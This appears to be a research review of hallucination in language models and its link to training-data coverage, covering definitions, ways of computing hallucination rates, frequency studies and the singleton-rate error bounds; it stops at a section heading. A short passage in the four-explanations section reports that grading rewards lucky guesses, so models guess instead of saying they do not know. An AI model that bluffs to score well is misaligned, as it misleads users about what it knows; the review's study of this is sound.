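# Hallucination in language models and training-data coverage: the evidence, and the disclosures that would let researchers test the link

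## Hallucination, training data and coverage: what the question is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to look up facts, and some of the answers are fluent but false. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. A common explanation is that the model produces something that only sounds right when its training data, the text it learned from, contained little about the subject. Testing this explanation requires measuring how often a model makes errors about a subject and how much its training data contained about that subject. Researchers define each of these measures in several inconsistent ways.

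### Which errors count

On the plainest definition, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, whether or not the truth was in its training data. OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word in roughly this sense. For the paper behind that post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

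A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something with no source, such as a paper or court case that does not exist. The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One, a Llama model from Meta, gave the title "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and said it was written at MIT in 2007. The real dissertation has another title and dates from 2001. The chatbot invented the title, whereas the false birthdays were real dates attributed to the wrong man.

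Some researchers define hallucination differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for wrong answers that express no doubt, as would Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, depart further from the plain definition. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, whether or not it is true of the world. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked after the Paris games for the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination.

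The plain definition counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. Outsiders can apply it without seeing the training data, which matters because nobody outside the companies can see the data for the leading models. It also avoids referring to the training data, which would assume part of the link between data and error that researchers want to test.

Misreading a supplied document and faulty reasoning are two other kinds of error to set aside. As an example of misreading, Bang and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in a text placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the text, they took place. A model that answers "Paris" gives the true location but misreports the document. As an example of faulty reasoning, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. The error arises because the model receives the word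 in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) instead of separate letters, not because it lacks a fact. A sister model that spells the word out step by step counts correctly.

That leaves answers from memory to questions with a definite answer. With web search, a model can fetch text it never stored, so its errors also depend on when it searches, what it finds and how well it reads the results. The effect of search is hard to isolate from test scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, uses different questions to test memory and search, so the gap between a model's two scores does not measure what search adds.

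### How a model gets its facts

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare name may be split into several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large collection of documents and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. If a document gives someone's birthday as 1 April, training on that sentence makes "April" slightly more probable after that person's name, and this small change is all the model retains of the fact.

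Repetition matters because each further mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction, while millions of unrelated sentences adjust them in other directions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the expected adjustment as proportional to how often the fact occurs. Rare facts give a sparse and noisy signal that later training can overwrite. Almost every sentence in the collection helps a model learn spelling, but only the sentences that mention a particular birthday help it learn that date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong, with dates that may appear in only one obituary.

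Pretraining produces the base model. Given the words "was born on" after an unfamiliar name, the base model still has to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and most of the probability goes to tokens that look like dates. It can therefore produce a fluent false answer while working normally. Its probabilities can even be calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to each of 365 birthdays is perfectly calibrated, even though the birthday it gives is nearly always wrong.

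Developers give each source a mixture weight, the share of training data drawn from that source, which can differ from its share of the collected data. An encyclopedia might make up 1% of the collected data but 4% of the training data, because the developer repeats it several times and uses only a fraction of the ordinary web pages. Two models with the same collected data can therefore have been trained on the same fact a different number of times.

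Post-training, the later stages of training, uses examples, ratings and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. It can add facts, but it also shapes what the model does when it lacks a fact, particularly whether it abstains (declines to answer or says "I don't know").

A model won't necessarily recall a fact that appears in its training data. The memory test in Cheng and colleagues' suite has 2,104 questions, all answerable from Wikipedia, which developers are widely thought to include in training. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the fifteen models they tested, got 76.4% right, and the worst got 15.7%. The researchers made the test hard by keeping only questions that five open models had all failed, but a complete absence of the facts from the training data is still unlikely to explain the failures. Kim and colleagues partly separate the possible causes by rewording the question. If any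 rewording brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. If none does, the fact may have been missing from the training data, or present but poorly learned. Researchers could distinguish those two possibilities by inspecting the training data, but not by questioning the model.

### Five things called coverage

Coverage is how much the training data says about a subject or fact, and people use the word for at least five quantities:

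- the total size of the training data;
- the amount of text on one subject;
- the number of documents that deal with it;
- the exposure count, which is the number of times one particular fact or entity appeared in training, repeats included;
- the span of dates the data covers.

A hypothetical corpus shows how much these measures of coverage can differ. Suppose it has 20 million tokens, half in 10,000 short articles about football clubs and half in 500 long county surveys of parish churches. Each half states one fact per hundred tokens, so each contains 100,000 statements. The football articles repeat the same 1,000 facts, while the surveys contain 100,000 different facts, each stated once.

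| | Football clubs | Parish churches |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the corpus | 20 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
| Text on the subject | 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Documents on the subject | 10,000 | 500 |
| Distinct facts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Exposure count of each fact | 100 | 1 |
| Dates of the documents | 2005–2024 | 1900–1985 |

A subject breakdown, which lists the amount of training data for each subject, would show the two halves as equal. So would a size range, such as 5 to 20 million tokens, given in place of the exact figure. Yet if recall depends on repetition, a model trained on this corpus should answer the football questions far better. It would also have no information about a church that closed in 1998. A count query, which returns how often a name or fact appears without showing the text, would reveal the difference in repetition.

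The average exposure count also doesn't show how unevenly statements are spread across facts. If the football half still had 1,000 facts and 100,000 statements, but 100 famous facts appeared 991 times each and the other 900 once each, the average would still be 100, even though 90% of the facts appeared only once. Those 900 are the long tail, the many facts that each appear only a few times, and real text collections are heavily skewed this way. Researchers also use a singleton rate, which is the number of facts appearing exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If each statement is one example, the singleton rate here is 900 out of 100,000, or 0.9%, although 90% of the distinct facts are singletons. "The share of facts seen once" could refer to either figure, so anyone quoting it has to specify which they mean.

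Mixture weights also affect exposure. If the developer trains on the church surveys four times, each church fact has an exposure count of 4, but the collected text is still 10 million tokens. Badhe and colleagues add that rarity has several dimensions, including language, culture, specialist field and time. For example, a fact can be common in Amharic text and almost absent from English text.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

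The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the 80 it attempted, or 60% of the 50 it did not answer correctly. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Cheng and colleagues report "attempted accuracy", whose complement is roughly the share of attempts that were wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions.

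The choice matters for real models. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all answers | 30% | 26% | 75% |
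| answers attempted | 37.5% | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 60% | 33% | 99% |

The two models show about the same knowledge on this test, but one is wrong almost three times as often. In the middle row, the figures are closer, at 54 and 76.

Dividing wrong answers by the questions a model failed to get right can also make a knowledgeable model look bad, because few such questions are left. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, with 79% right and a net score of 67. If the net score is still the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as in the original paper, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is 57% of those it did not get right. In 2025 the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% by the same formula, but it got just 16% of all questions right and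 about 22% wrong. The question sets differ somewhat between the two versions, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but Fable clearly has the higher hallucination rate despite getting a smaller share of all questions wrong.

No single rate can measure how much a model knows, because models differ in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of items. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on nearly 59%, because Llama declined far more often. A study that compared these hallucination rates with the models' training data and found a matching difference in coverage would wrongly attribute the effect of abstention to coverage. Such a study needs separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

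### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for hallucination. The first is that models make things up where their training data was sparse, because they learn a fact only weakly from a few mentions. The second is a statistical argument that facts seen only once set a minimum error rate for base models, even when the data contains no errors. The third is that training and grading give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so models guess. The fourth is interference and error in the data, which lead a model to repeat a frequent association instead of a rarer truth, or to copy a false statement. All four can be partly true, even of a single answer. For example, someone's birthday may appear only once in the training data, the model may confuse them with a more famous namesake, and post-training may have taught it to give any date rather than none.

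Less coverage may not always mean more hallucination. *HalluHard* (2026) found that, on short questions about artworks and research papers, models were more likely to abstain when the item did not exist than when it was real but obscure. A little coverage may be worse than none if it makes a name familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer but doesn't teach it the details. Checking this would require counts of how often the obscure items appear in the training data, and the developers of the leading models publish almost nothing at that level of detail.

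## The view that models make things up where the training data is sparse

The coverage view rests on two claims. The first is that a model learns a fact poorly if the fact seldom appears in its training data. The second is that a model asked about a fact it has learned poorly will usually give a false answer instead of declining to answer. Researchers have tested the first claim far more thoroughly than the second.

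### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) were among the first to compare a model's answers with counts from its own training data. They used questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Searching hundreds of gigabytes for every possible wording of a fact is impractical, so they ran an entity linker, a program that tags each mention of a person, place or thing with a unique identifier. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Tagging 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

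Checking whether a document mentions both the question's entity and the answer's entity is a rough way to find relevant documents. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but insufficient, and the rest contained nothing useful. Still, it matters that the two entities appear together. Accuracy also rose overall with the count of either entity alone, but this correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

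The main test covered two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when the training data contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about ten thousand. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but accuracy depended on the number of relevant documents in every model.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. The people who had annotated Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the Wikipedia page in front of them, so this shows only that the answers were easy to find on a page. The researchers got stronger evidence by putting the right Wikipedia paragraph into the models' prompts. With that text, GPT-Neo models also did best on the questions about rare facts,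 which suggests that they had failed from memory because they lacked the fact.

The researchers then changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

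This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because it changes the training data but keeps the questions the same. However, the second model was also trained for 30% fewer steps, and deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence removes a lot of other information about Dante. The experiment also compares all of the documents with none of them, so it can't show how much a model gains from a hundred documents instead of ten. Training on invented facts can show this, because researchers set the number of repetitions themselves.

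Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare facts. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted closely (R² = 0.98). The line reaches human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as one quadrillion, or 10¹⁵. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the higher estimate is almost six million times the size of the largest. The extrapolation also assumes that nothing about training improves except size.

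"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" also doubts that more data would help, because collections gathered by different people in different ways tend to have few documents about the same facts. It counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five text collections, from Wikipedia to the 825-gigabyte Pile, and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 when it compared the counts from different collections. For trivia at least, an open collection may therefore be a fair guide to which facts are rare in a closed one.

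### Page views instead of counts

Nobody outside OpenAI could count documents in GPT-3's training data, because OpenAI had not released it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which anyone can look up. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by filling 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of…?", with facts from Wikidata, a free database.

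Among the ten models tested on PopQA, the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a right answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Size made little difference on the 4,000 least popular questions, where GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right and the best GPT-3 model got 19%. But Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did steadily better on rare facts. The two groups defined rarity differently, and the least-viewed subjects in PopQA may have had too few mentions for any model of the time to learn.

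Some of those right answers were probably guesses. A person's name often indicates their nationality, and a model asked for the colour of something can guess a common colour such as red. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in and did not rise with popularity, but it did rise on questions about directors, which are hard to guess.

As Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, page views also measure what people read about now, which may differ from how much text existed when a developer collected the data. Popular and obscure subjects also differ in more than the amount of text about them. More editors have checked a popular subject's Wikidata entry, so the answer used for grading is more likely to be right. An obscure subject is also more likely to have a famous namesake. For example, GPT-4 attributed a 1996 book called *Choke* by Stuart Woods to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote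 a much better-known novel with the same title. Low popularity predicts that error, but confusion between the two books may have caused it as much as a lack of text about Woods's.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. measured only accuracy, so "I don't know" counted the same as a false answer. For most of the models they tested, this probably made little difference. BLOOM and GPT-Neo are base models, and every example question in their prompts had an answer, so most of their incorrect responses would have been false statements. Assistants can decline to answer, so their accuracy and hallucination rate can fall together.

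*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the source of the *Choke* example, did separate wrong answers from missing ones. The researchers wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects, and told each model to answer "unsure" if it was not confident. They ranked the subjects by popularity, using measures such as votes on a film site, and split them into three groups, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. The most popular group, the head, contained only 767 film titles, while the least popular, the tail, contained 7.5 million. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

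| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, middle | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

Both models knew less about obscure subjects, but GPT-4 made fewer false statements about them per question asked because it declined to answer far more often. Its accuracy on films fell from 59.3% for the most popular to 10.9% for the least popular, while its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 14.8% to 14.7%. Llama 2 declined about as often on famous subjects as on obscure ones, so it made more false statements about the obscure ones.

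The last column favours the coverage view for both models: when they did answer, they were wrong more often about obscure subjects.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, measured false statements directly. They counted how often each entity appears in Wikipedia, kept the 5,000 most frequent and split them into ten groups by frequency. They then asked ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model to introduce about 100 entities from each group. GPT-4 broke the responses into factual statements and judged each one. A response that only declined to answer did not count as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was lowest in the most frequent group, which accounted for more than 85% of all the mentions, and rose in three steps to the least frequent group.

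All of these entities are fairly famous, since even the last group comes from the top 5,000. The study therefore shows a frequency effect well above the long tail, but not what happens in the tail. Another limitation is that GPT-4 judged the statements from its own memory, which is probably less reliable for less famous entities. Human annotators agreed with more than 91% of its judgements in each of five subject areas, but on different questions.

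Li and colleagues also tested whether more training data reduces hallucination. They compared 11 versions of Baichuan 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, saved after between about 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model's scores on general benchmarks improved as training went on. Its hallucination rate went up and down, but fell overall in biomedicine, science and open-domain questions. It did not fall overall in finance and education.

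This result is evidence against the idea that a larger total number of training tokens is enough. It is weaker evidence about coverage of particular facts, because the researchers did not count how many of the added tokens dealt with finance or education. Many of the questions in those areas were also open-ended and came from websites and everyday conversation, so a false statement in an answer may be bad advice rather than the result of a missing fact.

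They also concluded that specialised training data can sharply reduce hallucination in its own field, but their figures support this only weakly. Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific text, produced false statements in 42% of its science answers, compared with 47% for GPT-NeoX. Falcon, trained mostly on general web pages, had a lower rate than either, at 37%. The three models also differ in size.

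### Concepts that do not exist

Researchers cannot easily find thousands of rare facts and check what a model says about each one. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing concepts. They recombined parts of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and producing events such as the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and kept 62,411 invented concepts. They then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Since there is nothing true to say about an invented concept, they counted any response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

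The study tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Of those six, Gemma 3 12B had a hallucination rate of 73.3%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. None of them can have learned much about concepts that do not exist, so a lack of data cannot explain the tenfold difference between Gemma and Llama.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated about 6% of the invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a meaning for about 42% when asked what they meant. Extra training in a field did not reliably reduce hallucination. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated less about invented medical terms than the general version, but a medical and a legal version of Mistral both hallucinated more than the original.

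Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. To check this, they collected real concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma and others with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, the abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate on rare concepts, but only 0.306 with the rate on common ones. The ways models abstained, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different spelling, were also similar for invented and rare concepts. On a scale from 0 (identical proportions of each kind of response) to 1 (no overlap), the median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

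These figures compare willingness to answer, and the comparison did not check whether responses about real but rare concepts were true. The correlation could also be high even if models consistently abstained more on one kind of concept than on the other, and *HalluHard* did find that models abstained more on nonexistent items than on obscure real ones. PhantomBench is therefore good evidence about which models will attempt an answer when they know little, but it doesn't show that false statements become more common as coverage falls. Jung and Gonen treat this link as well established, citing Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues, although both studies measured accuracy.

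### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Most studies relating frequency to accuracy used models from 2022 and 2023. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to know whether a model that gets a question wrong never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded in most attempts on either task. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the text, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club. They counted the fact as recalled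 only if the model answered each of the four correctly in most attempts.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The gap between popular and obscure subjects was mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. When the model could reason before answering, that 21-point gap shrank to 12.5 points.

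If this is right, the coverage view needs revising for the strongest models. Frequency still predicts error, but many of the errors concern facts the model has stored but cannot recall when asked an ordinary question. The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters also looks far too pessimistic, although nobody has rerun the original test on these models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

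However, the storage test was easier to pass than the recall test. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Because nearly all facts passed the storage test, it could show little difference between popular and obscure subjects. Developers also value Wikipedia highly as training data, so even its least-read pages may have appeared in that data several times. The result may not hold for a fact that appears once in a local newspaper.

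A model can also recognise a subject but get specific facts about it wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, the rate of errors on specific facts was about 25% lower for large proprietary models than for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the rate of failing to recognise the subject at all was lower by much more. A study that counts only how often a name appears could therefore overestimate how accurate a model is on the details.

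### How much a count predicts

Open models let researchers compare errors with counts from the training data, and the results look inconsistent at first. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, OLMo's probability of recalling a fact correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency.

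Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found a much weaker link. They counted how often short sequences of words from each question appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama, another open model. They then measured how well those counts separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On general-knowledge questions, the counts scored about 0.6. The model's own confidence predicted errors better. Yona and colleagues put the usual score for confidence measures at 0.70 to 0.85 across many models and tasks.

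Part of the discrepancy arises because document counts can predict the average error across thousands of facts well and still be a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. Suppose half of a set of questions had ten relevant documents each and half had ten thousand, with the accuracies of 25% and 55% that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM. Accuracy would more than double from the first half to the second, but ranking the questions by document count would give an AUROC of only about 0.66, because the model would still get many common facts wrong and some rare ones right.

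Zhang and colleagues also used a crude count of word sequences. For a question about the Communist Manifesto, they counted sequences such as "Published on Feb", whose frequency has nothing to do with who wrote the pamphlet. They scored any answer that did not exactly match the reference as a hallucination, so refusals and correct answers in different words were counted along with false statements.

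Even a count of the right entity can be ambiguous, because one entity may have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the training data of open models, including Pythia and OLMo 2, to count separately how often each entity appears under any name and how often it appears under the name in the question. A single count would hide the difference when a question uses a well-covered person's rare nickname.

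The clearest recent evidence against the coverage view comes from medicine. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Claude models on passages from hospital records. The models had to supply each marked phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition. To see whether rare concepts caused more of these errors, the researchers counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between this count and the rate of invalid codes was −0.04, close to no relationship.

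The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells competing software, but anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code exists. The frequency measure is a bigger problem. The researchers correlated the error rate with the frequency itself, whereas the studies of general knowledge used its logarithm. A few very common concepts can dominate the correlation and hide a trend among the rest. More importantly, hospital records are mostly private, and doctors write "hypertension" in them instead of its code number. A condition can therefore be common in hospitals while its code rarely appears on the web. A fair test would need the number of times each code appears next to its concept in the models' training data, which only OpenAI and Anthropic could count.

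## The view that facts seen only once set a minimum error rate

On the coverage view, a model hallucinates because it remembers rare facts poorly. According to a second explanation, a base model that perfectly recalled error-free training data would still produce false statements, and researchers can estimate the minimum rate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in that data.

### Estimating what is missing

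The argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next item in a random sample will be new. Suppose someone collects ten statements of people's birthdays at random from the web. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give the birthdays of a village doctor, a goalkeeper and a piano teacher. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about a new person is 30%.

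We can see why by setting aside one of the ten statements at random and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They won't if the statement was about the doctor, the goalkeeper or the teacher, which has a three in ten chance.

Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. The supplement to Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a 99%-confidence margin of error: 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N), where N is the number of samples. The margin is more than 100 percentage points with ten samples and about 0.6 with a million.

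The doctor, the goalkeeper and the teacher are in the training data, so a model with perfect memory would get their birthdays right. The argument is about people absent from the data. The one-off statements are only a way to estimate how often such people would come up.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023) connected this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a base model that writes statements without a prompt. If 30% of new birthday statements in real text are about people missing from the training data, a model that imitates the text well should write about such people in roughly 30% of its birthday statements. But it has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so almost all of these statements will be false.

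A model could avoid errors by repeating only statements from its training data. But it would be badly calibrated, because it would give zero probability to new statements, which appear 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text. They apply this to the meaning of a statement, so different wordings of one fact count together.

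They assumed that the training data is true, that each document contains at most one fact, that possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that nothing in the data indicates which of the missing statements are true. With 99% confidence, the share of generated statements that are hallucinations is then at least:

singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

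Here n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for statements such as who ate what, where and when, because the false combinations far outnumber the true ones. But for birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so at this level of confidence the original bound gives a minimum error rate above zero only if the singleton rate is above 82%.

The bound can apply separately to each type of fact, including references. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so few papers should appear only once in a large web collection. Under the theory, there is therefore no statistical reason for models to invent papers, although they often do. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

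### Generating and judging

In the 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and Vempala worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang to derive a tighter bound. They compared generating statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In this task, half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can do the task if researchers count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They proved that:

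error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the share of the model's output above the probability threshold and the share of real text above it.

An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the model wrongly rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text. If it is calibrated, about 30% of its own output must also fall below the threshold of 1/|E|. Nearly all of that output is false, because true statements with such low probabilities can account for very little of it. Suppose the model also wrongly accepts 10% of the possible false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least another 10% of its output. The error rate is therefore at least 40%, minus the small corrections. The 40% is twice the misclassification rate of 20%, which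 is the average of 30% and 10%.

The researchers connected this to counts using the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

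If a question never appears with an answer in the training data, training gives the model no information about the correct one. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the answer as if it were chosen after training. Any method of judging whether an answer to such a question is valid is wrong half the time on average. The proof doubles this rate to bound the model's rate of generating errors, which gives an error rate of one on these questions. The overall error rate is therefore at least about the probability of drawing one of these unanswered questions, which the singleton rate estimates.

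The resulting Theorem 2 holds with at least 99% probability for any training method:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The error rate is the share of all the base model's responses that are false, with abstentions included in the total.
- |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".
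- The term with N allows for chance in which examples end up in the training data.
- δ is again the miscalibration, now measured on answers to questions.

The theorem also includes an upper bound, which comes from a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data. When a question is missing from the data, the model abstains at the same rate as real text and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The minimum error rate for calibrated models therefore cannot be much above the singleton rate. A real model can still have a higher error rate, because it does not retain every answer in its training data.

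### How much data the bound needs

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the term 2/|E| is 0.55 percentage points. The correction for chance depends on N, the number of statements of birthdays in the training data, not the total number of documents.

| Birthday statements (N) | Correction for chance, in points | Minimum error rate | Upper bound for the memorising model |
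|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none | 32.9% |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The minimum error rate rises above zero at about 330,000 birthday statements. With a million statements, accepting 90% confidence instead of 99% reduces the correction only from 11.8 points to 10.3.

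When the singleton rate is lower, the bound needs far more data to be positive. At a rate of 1%, it needs about 1.3 billion statements, and below 0.55% it is never positive. The bound also sets no positive minimum for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so the researchers proved a separate result for multiple choice.

The introduction to the OpenAI paper loosely states that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem divides the number of facts seen once by the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts, which gives 0.9% instead of 90% in the football example. Its error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up more often.

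### Which assumptions fail

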